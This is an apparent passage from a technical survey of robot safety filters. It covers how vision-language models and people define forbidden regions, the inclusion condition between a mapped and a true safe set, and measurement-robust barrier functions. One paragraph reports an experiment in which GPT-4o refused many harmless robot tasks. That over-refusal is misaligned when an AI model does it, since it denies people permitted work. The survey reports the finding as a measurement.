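The laptop rule needs to know what the robot is holding. A mobile robot can face hazards that don't depend on its load, such as a wet floor. Ravichandran and colleagues handle these with a system called CORE. Its vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, looks at the robot's current camera image and lists the relevant classes. It then writes predicates, each of which combines a class with one of four spatial operators:

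- ON(floor) selects the pixels of a surface that the model judges fit or unfit for driving.
- NEAR(table) selects the pixels of a solid object that the robot could hit.
- AROUND(wet_floor_sign) selects the object's pixels and a border around them.
- BETWEEN(traffic_cone) selects the convex hull of all the cones' pixels, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them.

The safe part of the image consists of all pixels in the safe predicates minus those in the unsafe ones. Treating everything else as unsafe is a sensible default for solid objects. If the model omits a box, the box's pixels still aren't floor, so they remain unsafe. But if it omits a wet floor sign, only the sign's own pixels remain unsafe, and the wet floor around it is marked safe.

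When the model does notice the sign, the steps are:

1. It outputs ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe.
2. SAM 3, an open-vocabulary segmentation model, finds the pixels of the floor and the sign.
3. Software widens the sign's mask with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds about 25 pixels on every side, and removes the widened mask from the floor.
4. Software projects the pixels onto the floor grid described earlier, where safe and unsafe points vote on each cell, and sets h to the signed distance to the edge of the safe cells.

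The border has a fixed width in pixels, so its width in metres depends on the view. For the camera on the Spot robot, 25 pixels cover 18 cm at 4 m and 32 cm at 7 m. The border also extends much farther toward the robot than sideways. If the camera is 0.7 m above the floor and the sign is 4 m away, the 25 rows of pixels below the sign cover the floor between about 3.2 m and 4 m from the camera, so the border reaches about 80 cm toward the robot.

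The unsafe region can therefore shrink as the robot approaches. A patch of floor 25 cm to the side of the sign is inside the border when the robot is 7 m away but outside it at 4 m. Because the grid gives close views more weight, the later view can override the earlier one. Measuring the border in metres on the floor, after the projection, would avoid this.

The barrier condition then works as it does for any distance field. CORE uses α(h) = 0.25h and a top speed of 0.35 m/s, so the filter starts to slow the robot 1.4 m from the edge of the safe set.

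### How well CORE worked

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In six tasks, the nominal command led the robot into a hazard that collision avoidance would miss, such as the area behind a line of cones, the space within a metre of a working forklift, or a stretch of grass beside a sidewalk. In six others, the nominal command was safe and the filter was supposed to let the robot finish. They ran each task five times.

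| Method | All 60 trials | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE with the true rules given | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules fixed beforehand | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Geometry only | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

The geometry-only filter scored 50% by completing every safe task and preventing no violations. A language model that had never seen the site wrote the fixed rules, so they were generic, such as avoiding hazard indicators. This makes them a weak baseline for a site whose hazards someone has already listed. The true rules show roughly what such a list could achieve, and CORE came within two trials of their score without a list.

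CORE failed in three trials. In two, the model gave the wrong rules at key moments and identified the hazard too late. In the third, noisy depth readings created phantom obstacles that blocked a safe route.

On the Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials, with the same rate for safe and unsafe tasks. The geometry-only filter again completed every safe task but prevented no violations. One of CORE's four failures came from a rule that was too strict, and the other three came from hazards that the system misplaced or misdetected. The published breakdown attributes failures in 9.0% of trials to errors in locating hazards, 3.9% to wrong rules, and none to enforcement.

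The filtering was easy because a velocity-controlled robot can always stop. Almost all the difficulty is in deciding what the unsafe set is and where it is.

On 100 images from the same environments, Gemma 3 27B got 91% of the safe predicates and 85% of the unsafe ones right, averaging 4.1 seconds per image. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds but got only 67% of the unsafe ones right. Without written reasoning, the 27B model was 1.3 seconds faster, but its scores fell to 61% on safe predicates and 77% on unsafe ones. A robot moving at 0.35 m/s travels 1.4 m in 4.1 seconds, and segmentation adds an average of 0.75 seconds to the processing time.

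CORE did better in its driving trials than on single images, probably because the robot usually sees a hazard several times before reaching it. Ravichandran and colleagues also use these repeated sightings to derive a probability bound, which the section on missed objects covers.

### Regions that a person names

An object may be off limits for a reason the robot can't see, such as a rug that was expensive. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a person tell the robot what to avoid while it drives, for example "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". OWLv2, a detector that accepts free text, draws a box in the image around whatever matches the phrase. The software uses the depth image to project the box onto the floor and adds that area to the places the robot must not enter.

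The filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead of a hand-built barrier function. For every combination of position and heading, it calculates whether some sequence of commands can keep the robot out of the forbidden places, even under the worst disturbance within fixed bounds. The resulting value function is positive where this is possible, so it serves as h, and it accounts for how fast the robot can turn. However, the software must recalculate the function whenever someone adds a region. Santos and colleagues start each calculation from the previous solution, since most of the map has not changed, but an update still took 3 seconds in one study.

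The wording made a large difference in a simulated home gym. The forbidden area was 0.83 times its true size for "floormat and weights" and 4.04 times its true size for "exercise station", where the box covered most of the room. In a hallway, four different names for a rug all gave about the right area. The overlap with the true region was low in both scenes, mainly because the software ignored distant pixels.

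Santos and colleagues then compared four controllers, running each once in the gym and once in the hallway. Only the filter that received the spoken rule avoided both the obstacles and the named region. The route planner failed when it was given the same region without a filter. In the gym, the robot found no way around the region and collided.

The filter kept the robot out of the region if the instruction came early enough for the update to finish. When the instruction came 12 seconds into the drive, the robot could not avoid the region completely, and the filter steered it out as fast as possible. In a test with a real robot and caution tape, the filtered route took 26.2 seconds, while the planner that cut through the taped area took 17.6 seconds.

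The update rule only adds regions. If the detector draws a box around the wrong thing once, the area stays forbidden, and the person cannot lift the restriction.

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, give the region a more precise shape. GPT-4o turns the instruction into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object and a buffer distance. Two segmentation models then find the object. One accepts free text but draws rough outlines, and the other draws accurate outlines without using the text, so the software keeps the accurate regions that overlap the rough ones. It builds a 3D model of each named object, flattens it onto the floor and defines

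hᵢ = (distance to the flattened object) − bufferᵢ

The overall h is the smallest of these values. Flattening makes it possible to enforce rules such as "do not go beneath tables". A laser scanner near the floor detects only the table's legs, so the space between them appears free, but the flattened tabletop covers that space.

The filter simulates random command sequences over a short horizon and picks a safe one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not formally guarantee the robot will always have a safe sequence left. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

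Feng and colleagues ran five simulated trials of each instruction with noise-free sensors. For "beneath" rules, the robot using their method never entered the forbidden space and reached the goal in 92% of trials. With the box method of Santos and colleagues, it stayed out in 96% of trials and reached the goal in 80%. For forbidden zones such as rugs and a swimming pool, the boxes were so large that the robot timed out in 45% of trials, compared with 5% for the flattened shapes. Both methods used Feng and colleagues' filter, so the difference comes from how each method locates and shapes the region.

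They also told a real robot in a cluttered office not to go under a standing desk. With their method, it went around the desk. With the geometric filter it drove underneath, and with the box method it got stuck.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that takes camera images and a phrase such as "avoid the [object]", without needing explicit object positions. It was tested only in simulated manipulation. Such a filter avoids shape-fitting errors, but it gives engineers no explicit region to inspect before the robot moves.

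### Who decides what is unsafe

| Design | Who identifies the hazard | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | Language model | Names of the objects and a scene description |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Vision-language model | Camera image |
| Sosa Guzmán and colleagues | Vision-language model | Camera image and the robot's task |
| Santos and colleagues | Person | The person's own knowledge |
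| Feng and colleagues | Person, with a language model filling in details | The person's instruction |

A model given only object names cannot determine whether a cup is full unless the name or the scene description includes that information. CORE takes the scene as input but not the task, and Sosa Guzmán and colleagues criticise it for producing the same hazard region for every task. That is fine for a patrol robot, but it would keep a cleaning robot away from the spill it is supposed to mop up.

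One experiment tested how much the extra information helps by letting GPT-4o refuse dangerous tasks. It refused 58 of 90 harmless tasks when given the task and a written description of the scene, 49 when given an image instead of the description, and none when it had the image and also had to answer by choosing from a fixed set of functions. All versions refused every truly dangerous task.

The share of hazards missed also depended on the model, ranging from 0.7% to 73.9% across seven models with an ordinary prompt. GPT-6 missed 2.5% with the prompt and 3.8% with the fixed functions. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7% with the prompt and 23.6% with the functions, so a format that helps one model can make another less safe.

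A person can express preferences that no model could infer from an image, but they have to be present, notice the hazard and mention it in time. Feng and colleagues partly address this with instructions such as "Fruits can fall from the trees", which state a fact and leave the language model to infer the rule. The robot respected these vaguer instructions in every trial but reached its goal in only 60% of trials, because it often timed out.

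In all five designs, engineers still decide which kinds of region are possible. They wrote the 12 relations, the four operators and the form, and they chose the height of the pillar and the 50 pixels. A language model can choose from these options but cannot add to them. For example, none of these vocabularies can represent heat damage that builds up the longer a plastic bowl stays near a stove, because the hazard depends on time as well as position.

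## What forward invariance means when the map is wrong

After a model or a person decides which regions are off limits, software marks them on the robot's map, and the filter uses that map to keep the robot in the perceived safe set. This protects real people and objects only if every state in the perceived safe set is also in the true safe set. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, likewise requires that the set a barrier function certifies contain no failure states.

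### The inclusion condition

Let S(t) be the true safe set at time t and Ŝ(t) the perceived safe set. Both can change during a run, the first because objects move and the second because the robot updates its map. The inclusion condition is

Ŝ(t) ⊆ S(t) at every time t of the run.

Suppose the filter keeps the robot's state x(t) in Ŝ(t) at every moment. If the inclusion condition also holds, every state in Ŝ(t) is in S(t), so x(t) is in S(t) and the robot is safe in the real scene. In this argument, barrier functions serve only to keep x(t) in Ŝ(t). If inclusion fails, at some moment the filter permits a state that is unsafe in the real scene, and nothing in the filter keeps the robot out of it.

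Read backwards, the proof gives a bound on risk. If the robot leaves the true safe set, then either the perceived set contained an unsafe state at some point or the robot left the perceived set. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ P(inclusion fails during the run) + P(enforcement fails during the run)

If the two probabilities are 4% and 1%, the chance of harm is at most 5%, whether or not the two kinds of failure are related.

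Enforcement fails when the real dynamics differ from the model, when commands arrive late, or when no feasible command exists. A map update can also put a stationary robot outside the perceived set, and the second term must include that case. Proofs often remove this term by assumption. For example, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) proves a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, assuming that the agent starts in a state with a safe action and never reaches a safe state that has none.

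The bound can be very loose. A map that lacks a chair two rooms away violates the inclusion condition, but the robot may never go there. One can restrict the condition to the region the robot will visit, but then the map's average error rate understates the risk, because missed obstacles look like open floor and the planner tends to choose routes through them. Suppose ten corridors lead to the goal, an obstacle blocks each of them, and the mapping system misses each obstacle independently 10% of the time. The chance that at least one corridor looks open is 65%, and the planner will then choose one that looks open and send the robot toward an unmapped obstacle.

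### Errors in the two directions

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) lists four kinds of perception error: missing an object, reporting a "ghost" object that does not exist, measuring an object's position or speed wrongly, and misreading its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. The effect of an error on a safety filter depends on whether it adds unsafe states to the perceived safe set or removes safe ones.

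| Error | Effect on the perceived safe set | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Too large where the object stands | The robot hits the object |
| Label with too small a margin | Too large in a ring around the object | The robot comes too close |
| Object mapped too small | Too large along the missing part | The robot hits that part |
| Displaced object | Too large on one side, too small on the other | The robot hits the exposed side |
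| Stale object that has since moved | Too large at the new place, too small at the old one | The robot hits the object and avoids an empty spot |
| Phantom obstacle | Too small | The robot stops or detours, or the program becomes infeasible |
| Label with too large a margin | Too small around the object | The same as for a phantom |

Only the first five rows violate the inclusion condition.

A position error can be small by the usual measures and still matter. In an example from the 2017 paper, a car drives at 30 m/s and another vehicle stands still 150 m ahead. A sideways error of 5 m is only 3.3% of that distance, but it is the difference between the stopped vehicle being in the car's lane, where the car has to start braking at 3 m/s², and being at the side of the road, where the car doesn't need to brake.

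Label errors can make a robot too cautious or not cautious enough. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tested whether segmentation models reject a prompt that doesn't fit the picture, such as the name of a living thing when the image shows a sculpture of one. Most of the models drew accurate masks, but their decisions to accept or reject such prompts correlated negatively with the right answers. If a statue is labeled as a person, the filter keeps the robot farther from it than necessary, which is usually harmless.

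Errors in the dangerous direction can be just as systematic. Yan (2026), in *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*, trained the final layer of an open-vocabulary segmentation model on 171 classes and then tested it on 150 classes from another dataset. The model lost 51 of them, meaning their overlap with the true regions was below 1%, although 28 of those had scored above 10% before the training. The model still produced confident masks, but it assigned the pixels to classes whose names were closer to the training list. In a second model, training raised the average score from 15.0 to 20.8 but increased the number of lost classes from 12 to 39.

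If a robot's map depends on such a model, looking again doesn't help, because the model makes the same mistake in each frame. The chance that inclusion fails is then close to 1 in a building that contains a hazard from a lost class and may be small elsewhere, so an average over buildings describes neither case. Yan found that the model is more likely to lose a class the less similar its name is to the nearest name in the training list, so one can partly predict the losses from the names alone, before the model sees an image. Checking a robot's list of hazards this way would take almost no effort.

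### When caution causes harm

The cases in the last two rows of the table are safe only if stopping or turning away is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the standard exception, in which a car brakes hard at high speed for an obstacle that isn't there while another car follows it.

A phantom can also push a robot into a real obstacle, because the barrier condition forces a robot outside its safe set to move back toward the boundary. Suppose a velocity-controlled robot with α(h) = 0.5h is 0.1 m from a real wall on its right. A bad depth frame then places a phantom over the robot, and the nearest way out is 0.4 m to the right. The phantom's constraint requires the robot to move right at 0.2 m/s or more, but the wall's constraint limits that speed to 0.05 m/s, so the program has no solution.

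Many filters avoid an undefined output by adding a slack variable, which permits a constraint violation at a large penalty. Derajić also does this and notes that the invariance guarantee applies only while the slack is zero. If the phantom and the wall share one slack variable, the smallest slack that works is 0.075 m/s, and the robot moves right at 0.125 m/s. The phantom's constraint weakens as the robot moves, but if the phantom stays in the map, the robot still touches the wall at 0.075 m/s. Letting only doubtful obstacles use the slack would prevent this, because the robot would then approach the wall no faster than the wall's constraint allows.

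Avoiding misses also leads to errors of excess caution. An empty perceived safe set always satisfies the inclusion condition, but it leaves the robot no permitted state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters at an equal rate of misses, with each accepting about the same share of hazardous actions. The filters guarded a simulated ball in a maze that contained a block visible only in the camera images, and each used a different learned encoding of the scene. The filter whose encoding was designed for safety refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. In the other two encodings, almost every safe action looked the same as some hazardous one, so the filter had to accept both or refuse both.

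### Three wrong maps

In the following cases, a velocity-controlled robot drives straight ahead at a nominal speed of 1 m/s, with α(h) = 0.5h. The robot is a point to keep the numbers simple.

An obstacle stands 2 m ahead of a robot whose map contains only a wall 5 m ahead. The computed h starts at 5 m, so the filter permits up to 2.5 m/s and passes the nominal 1 m/s command through unchanged. After 2 s the robot hits the obstacle, still moving at 1 m/s. At that moment h is 3 m, and the filter would still permit 1.5 m/s. The log contains no interventions or violations of the barrier condition. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop, so the mapping system would have to detect the obstacle within the first 1.5 s, and the chance of that depends on its detection probability.

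A robot should stay 1.0 m from people and 0.2 m from boxes, but its map labels a person as a box, though in the right place. The computed h is therefore 0.8 m too large everywhere along the robot's path. With the right label, the robot would start to slow down 3.0 m from the person and never come closer than 1.0 m. With the wrong label, it starts to slow down at 2.2 m and crosses the 1.0 m line 1.8 s later, still moving at 0.4 m/s. After another 2.8 s, it is 0.4 m from the person.

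Whether the inclusion condition fails depends on what the true safe set is meant to exclude. For a person who stands still, inclusion holds if the set excludes only contact, since the robot never comes closer than 0.2 m, but fails if the set excludes everything within 1.0 m. The larger margin allows for people moving. Someone who steps half a metre toward the robot from 0.4 m away will walk into it, while someone who does so from 1.0 m away will still have half a metre left. One remedy is to keep a set of plausible labels and use the largest margin among them.

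Suppose a box begins 2.0 m ahead of the robot, but the map places it at 2.1 m. Without a margin, the robot touches the box when the computed h is 0.1 m. By then it has slowed to 0.05 m/s, a twentieth of its speed when it hit the unmapped obstacle, although the risk bound counts both collisions as harm. A 0.1 m margin corrects the error by moving the boundary back to 2.0 m. On the far side of the box, the map already blocked 0.1 m of free floor, and the margin blocks another 0.1 m.

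A single condition covers all three cases. Suppose that for every point q on a real object, which requires a clearance m, the map contains a point q′ no more than e away from q, and the filter keeps a clearance of at least m + e around q′. Then for any robot position p that the filter permits, the triangle inequality gives

|p − q| ≥ |p − q′| − |q′ − q| ≥ (m + e) − e = m

so the robot keeps the required clearance and inclusion holds. The displaced box has e = 0.1 m, and the margin of 0.1 m is exactly enough. The mislabelled person has e = 0 but a clearance of 0.2 m in place of 1.0 m. For the unmapped obstacle, the nearest mapped point is on the wall, 3 m away, so the wall would need a margin of 3 m. A margin that large around every wall would close all corridors up to 6 m wide.

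The condition requires every real point to have a mapped point near it, but mapped points that correspond to nothing real do not affect it. The filter also doesn't need the gradient of the true h, because it keeps the robot inside the mapped safe set, which lies inside the true safe set when the condition holds.

An error in the robot's estimated position has the same effect as shifting the whole map. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes this as the central difficulty of control from perception. Measurement-robust barrier functions, covered in the next section, include a bound on that error in the constraint.

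### What the published guarantees promise

The papers discussed so far make claims of different strength, and the difference lies mostly in how they treat the inclusion term.

The narrowest claim is safety with respect to the map. Khass and colleagues explicitly make this claim for their Gaussian-splat filter, which omits the inclusion term. Derajić's guarantee is also relative to the map, but it allows for errors in a learned part of the barrier. The barrier is the distance to the nearest mapped obstacle minus a correction, learned by a neural network, that accounts for things like braking distance. The network's design keeps the correction from being negative, so the predicted safe set never contains a state inside a mapped obstacle, however poorly the network is trained. Derajić assumes that any hazard the sensors have not yet detected is far enough away for the robot to avoid it once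 they do.

Other papers claim safety if perception is accurate enough. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that with their filter "a human pilot cannot invoke a collision". This depends on their assumption that the map is fairly accurate. Their safety buffer is meant to cover errors in the map and in the drone's position, but they leave its size to "domain-specific knowledge". By the condition above, the buffer must be at least as large as the largest displacement plus the position error, and the flight tests measured neither. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) bases its proof on an ideal system, in which a perfect observer always reports what the controller needs and the controller uses those reports to keep the system safe. The hard part is then bringing the real perception system close enough to the ideal one.

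Ravichandran and colleagues quantify the inclusion term by giving a 10% bound on the chance that their robot ever enters an unsafe region during a trajectory. A third of that 10% covers environments in which the vision-language model cannot properly detect the hazard, and the rest covers missed detections in all other environments. The two parts add up, as the terms of the risk bound do. The enforcement term is zero by assumption, which is reasonable for a slow robot that can always stop, provided no map update makes its current position unsafe.

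A bound of 10% on the risk of violation per trajectory is the most useful kind of claim because it can be tested and found wrong. In simulation, the robot stayed out of the hazard in 28 of 30 unsafe trials. That fits the bound, but with so few trials it also fits any true success rate between about 78% and 99%. The bound is also conditional on a detection probability that the team estimated from images. Even if the bound is right, a 10% risk per trajectory is high for a robot that works all day. If trajectories were independent and each carried the full 10% risk, the chance of at least one violation in 20 of them would be 88%.

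### Whether to call it a safety guarantee

The main argument for the conditional guarantee is that it rules out control errors. Ravichandran and colleagues ran 45 trials in which the nominal command led into a hazard, and none of the failures came from enforcement, although with so few trials the result is consistent with a true enforcement failure rate of up to about 6%. Developers can concentrate on improving perception, and can replace the segmentation model without redoing the control proof.

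Engineers can also use the guarantee to decide what to measure. Standard map scores treat missed obstacle cells and free cells marked as obstacle alike. Suppose an obstacle covers 100 cells. One map marks 80 of them and nothing else, and another marks all 100 plus 25 free cells around them. Both have an intersection over union of 80%, but a robot can drive into the obstacle only if it uses the first map. A team that cares about inclusion would measure how far each real surface is from the nearest mapped one. If it has an accurate scan of the scene, it can do this on recorded data, without a moving robot.

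In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which was learned rather than a barrier function, was supposed to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. They trained one version on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images. The version with infrared prevented overheating in all 20 trials, and the version without it failed in 85% of them. The colour images did not show the temperature well enough, so better control would not have fixed the problem.

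A simple classifier that used only the model's encoding of the colour images judged whether the wax was too hot with 87% accuracy, but that figure is misleading because the wax was at a safe temperature most of the time. With safe and unsafe moments weighted equally, the accuracy was 63%, not far above chance. Kim and colleagues also describe a fix for robots without an infrared camera. Using infrared images only during training made the filter safer but also more cautious.

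The main argument against the term "safety guarantee" is that it sounds like a statement about the room. A robot can hit an unmapped obstacle while the guarantee still holds for the map, which someone buying a robot with a proven safety filter would not expect.

The proof may also remove the smaller part of the risk. If inclusion fails in 5% of runs and enforcement in 1%, perfect enforcement lowers the bound from 6% to 5%. Such failure rates are far too high for cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* sets a target of one at-fault accident per billion hours of driving. Its driving policy is provably safe given correct perception, so the remaining risk comes from hardware failures, software failures and perception mistakes. Without further assumptions, it would take more than a billion hours of test driving to show that perception mistakes are that rare, which is over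 3.3 million years of driving for an American who drives under 300 hours a year.

A filter that keeps a robot from hitting any mapped obstacle, whatever command the robot receives, is useful, and most learned policies don't offer that much. It is accurate to say that such a filter "avoids everything in its map". Saying that it "guarantees safety" is accurate only if the claim comes with a probability that the map includes what matters and an explanation of how that probability was estimated.

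## Objects mapped in the wrong place

A fixed margin can cover an obstacle that the map displaces by a fixed amount, like the box in the last section. But a robot's estimate of its own position drifts as it drives, so the displacement changes, and the gradient of h changes with it. Dean and colleagues developed measurement-robust barrier functions for this situation, which tighten the barrier condition enough to cover every error up to an assumed bound.

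### Deriving the tighter condition

Let x be the true state, x̂ the estimated state and ε the bound, so that ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε. The robot is safe if its command u satisfies the barrier condition at the true state:

c(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The filter can compute only c(x̂, u). To limit the difference between the two, the method uses three constants, called Lipschitz constants:

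- L_f is the most that ∇h·f, the effect of the drift on h, can change per unit of change in the state.
- L_g is the same limit for ∇h·g, the effect of the command on h.
- L_α is the same limit for α(h).

Since the estimate is off by at most ε, the drift term is off by at most εL_f and the α term by at most εL_α. The command multiplies the remaining term, which is therefore off by at most εL_g‖u‖. The true condition holds whenever

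c(x̂, u) ≥ ε(L_f + L_α + L_g‖u‖)

and the filter enforces this inequality. With ε = 0 it is the ordinary barrier condition. Because ‖u‖ appears in it, the filter has to solve a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic one, which is still fast enough for real-time control.

Suppose a velocity-controlled robot drives towards a wall at position 2 m, so that h = 2 − x, with α(h) = 0.5h. There is no drift, so L_f = 0. Speed towards the wall reduces h at the same rate everywhere, so L_g = 0 too, and L_α = 0.5. The condition becomes

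u ≤ 0.5(2 − ε − x̂)

With ε = 0.4 m, the speed limit reaches zero when the estimated position is 1.6 m. The true position is then between 1.2 and 2.0 m, so the robot has not passed the wall. In one dimension, the method is the same as moving the wall 0.4 m closer.

Near a round obstacle, the direction that leads away from it depends on where the robot is, so L_g is no longer zero. If h is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus a radius R, then L_g = 1/R. With R = 0.25 m and ε = 0.1 m, moving at 1 m/s in any direction adds 0.4 m/s to the right-hand side of the condition. This extra margin covers the case where the robot seems to be sliding past the obstacle but is heading into it. Once ε reaches R, the penalty for moving is at least as large as the benefit of moving straight away. The robot may then still move slowly if the computed h is above ε, but if the computed h is below ε, no command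 satisfies the condition, not even backing away.

### Two Segway tests

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a real Segway, which had to stay within 2 m of its starting point. A Segway has to roll forward to lean back before it can brake, so they combined the robust condition with a backup barrier that simulates one second of a balancing manoeuvre. They estimated the Segway's position from a stereo camera and motion sensors, and chose ε = 0.4 m by comparing these estimates with more accurate measurements.

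They then drove the Segway forward at its top speed of 1 m/s, once with each filter. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed inside the safe set, but the true position left it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both positions stayed inside. One run per filter is little evidence about reliability, but it shows that the error was large enough to make an ordinary filter fail. The robust filter ran 250 times a second on the robot's own computer.

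In an earlier simulation, Dean and colleagues trained an estimator on 800 labelled camera images to infer the Segway's position and tilt. They set the assumed error bound ε to 0.2. The Segway violated its tilt limits with the ordinary filter but not with the robust one, even though the largest error in the robust run was 0.201. The robust condition guards against the worst direction of error at every moment, so an error slightly above the bound need not cause a violation.

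In both studies, the teams estimated at least some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling states and taking the steepest slope they found. The true constants may be larger, so the proof applies to the real robot only if the sampling was fine enough.

### Where the bound comes from

The error bound is easiest to justify when it follows from how the sensor works. In *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026) put a radar on a four-legged robot. The radar measures the distance to an object and, through the Doppler effect, how fast that distance is changing. It sorts readings into bins of known width, which limits the errors in both. The team allowed for errors of 0.04 m in distance, 0.15 m/s in closing speed, 0.04 m/s in the robot's own speed and 3° in direction, which together tighten the barrier condition by 0.258 m/s.

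With a required distance of 0.5 m and α(h) equal to h per second, the robot is predicted to stop 0.758 m from a fixed object. In ten trials it stopped at 0.777 m on average, always within 5 cm of the prediction. Of the predicted 26 cm beyond the required distance, 4 cm comes from the distance error and the rest from errors in speed and direction. Doubling the gain in α would halve the part from speed and direction errors. In simulated encounters with approaching objects, the robot entered the 0.5 m buffer in all 508 cases without the margin and in two with it.

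A neural network that estimates distance from an image has no bin width. Dean and colleagues propose a bound based on how much training data lies near the current state:

error ≤ Lγ + σ/√N

N is the number of training examples recorded within a distance γ of the state, L describes how sensitive the estimate is to differences between nearby states, and σ reflects the noise in the training labels. If Lγ = 0.05 m and σ = 0.5 m, then 25 nearby examples give a bound of 0.15 m and 100 give 0.10 m. With no nearby examples, there is no bound. Engineers can use the formula to focus data collection on states where the barrier condition tolerates the least error.

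The formula comes from a simple estimator that averages nearby examples, and Dean and colleagues call it a simplified model. Even for that estimator, the formula holds with high probability at any one state, but not necessarily at every state simultaneously. The theory also treats the image as a fixed function of the state. A robot 2 m from a door is in the same state by day and by night, so daytime images count towards N at night, even if the network was never trained on a dark image.

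The practical alternative, measuring errors on recorded data, has a similar weakness. If none of 1,000 independent test frames has an error above 0.2 m, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of similar frames do. At ten frames a second, that still allows an error above 0.2 m every 33 seconds on average. The 0.3% bound may not hold for frames from a different building.

### Margins that grow on unfamiliar inputs

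*ATOM-CBF* (2025) replaces the fixed bound with one that depends on how unfamiliar the current input looks. It computes an uncertainty score in two ways. The first trains five copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their answers disagree. The second, SCOD, compares the network's sensitivity to the new input with a stored summary of its sensitivity to the training data. To turn scores into margins, *ATOM-CBF* divides the error by the score for each example in a labelled set and takes the largest ratio. While the robot drives, the filter multiplies the current score by this ratio and uses the result as ε.

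They simulated a small race car with a laser scanner. Its network had learned from round obstacles with radii of 0.1 to 0.5 m, and the test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. For a typical familiar scan, SCOD gave a distance margin of 0.16 m. Unfamiliar scans scored about 2.5 times as high, which raised the margin to about 0.40 m. Each filter drove 1,000 routes past the unfamiliar obstacles:

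| Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided | True distance within margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Adaptive, five networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

With the ordinary filter, the car never hit round obstacles like those in training. On the new shapes, the adaptive filter with SCOD was safer and more useful than the ordinary one. But the true distance was within the adaptive filter's margin only about a fifth of the time, so the robust barrier theorem's assumption was usually false. The absence of collisions must have other causes. One may be that the barrier only kept the car from pointing at the obstacle, which leaves room for large errors in distance.

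The five networks disagreed so much on unfamiliar scans that their score often rose tenfold or more. A tenfold rise turns a 0.18 m margin into 1.8 m, and the car often stopped permanently.

The method depends on the score being high whenever the network is wrong. If the network is confidently wrong, the low score and noticeable error make the distance ratio very large. Before computing the ratio, the team therefore discarded examples whose score was far from the average, about 15% of the total. With nearly all examples included, the ratio more than doubled, and the car reached its goal in 28.3% of runs instead of 96.1%. The version of the filter with the higher success rate does not account for errors that its score cannot detect.

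In a second simulation, a four-legged robot used a colour camera. With the ordinary filter, it collided in 2% of trials in scenes like the training data, and in 97% when the obstacle was a cube in fog-like light. With either adaptive filter, it never collided in the fog-like light. However, the robot had no goal to reach, so a filter that hardly let it move would have scored just as well.

### Learned margins for obstacle avoidance

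In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) design the filter without knowing the error bound ε. Their robust barrier function adds a penalty whose size depends on how strongly the command affects h and on chosen parameters. If the actual error is too large for those parameters, the filter guarantees only that the robot stays within a larger set than the intended one.

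*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) adjusts these parameters at every step, using the uncertainty that the robot's position-tracking software reports. The method was tested with a tracked robot on a raised concrete platform with two obstacles. Without the penalty, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over. With fixed parameters it stayed safe but was off its intended path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for the adaptive version.

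Rober, Jia and How (2026) tested several of these filters under larger errors in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. They argue that filters which add a penalty at the estimated state allow collisions as the error grows. Filters that require a single command to be safe for every possible state are too cautious. If the obstacle might be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, no steering direction is safe in both cases, so the robot slows down or stops.

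Their first filter takes the worst case of ∇h·f + α(h), the part of the barrier condition that doesn't depend on the command, over all states the robot could be in, but it evaluates the effect of the command only at the estimated state. For a velocity-controlled robot, this amounts to a margin of ε around the obstacle. The direction of ∇h may still be wrong, so after choosing a command the software can check whether it would be safe for every possible state. If the check succeeds, the barrier condition holds at the true state. If it fails, there is no guarantee for that step, and the team gives no figures on how often this happens.

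Their second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network. The network first learns to imitate the calculation, then trains in simulation, with penalties for collisions and unnecessary interventions. This filter has no guarantee. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights per filter past an obstacle of radius 0.25 m, with position errors of up to 0.3 m along each axis.

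| Filter | Unsafe flights | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 4.50 s |
| Robust barrier, low fixed penalty | 15.5% | 4.51 s |
| Robust barrier, high fixed penalty | 3.8% | 4.54 s |
| Robust barrier, adaptive penalty | 15.7% | 4.51 s |
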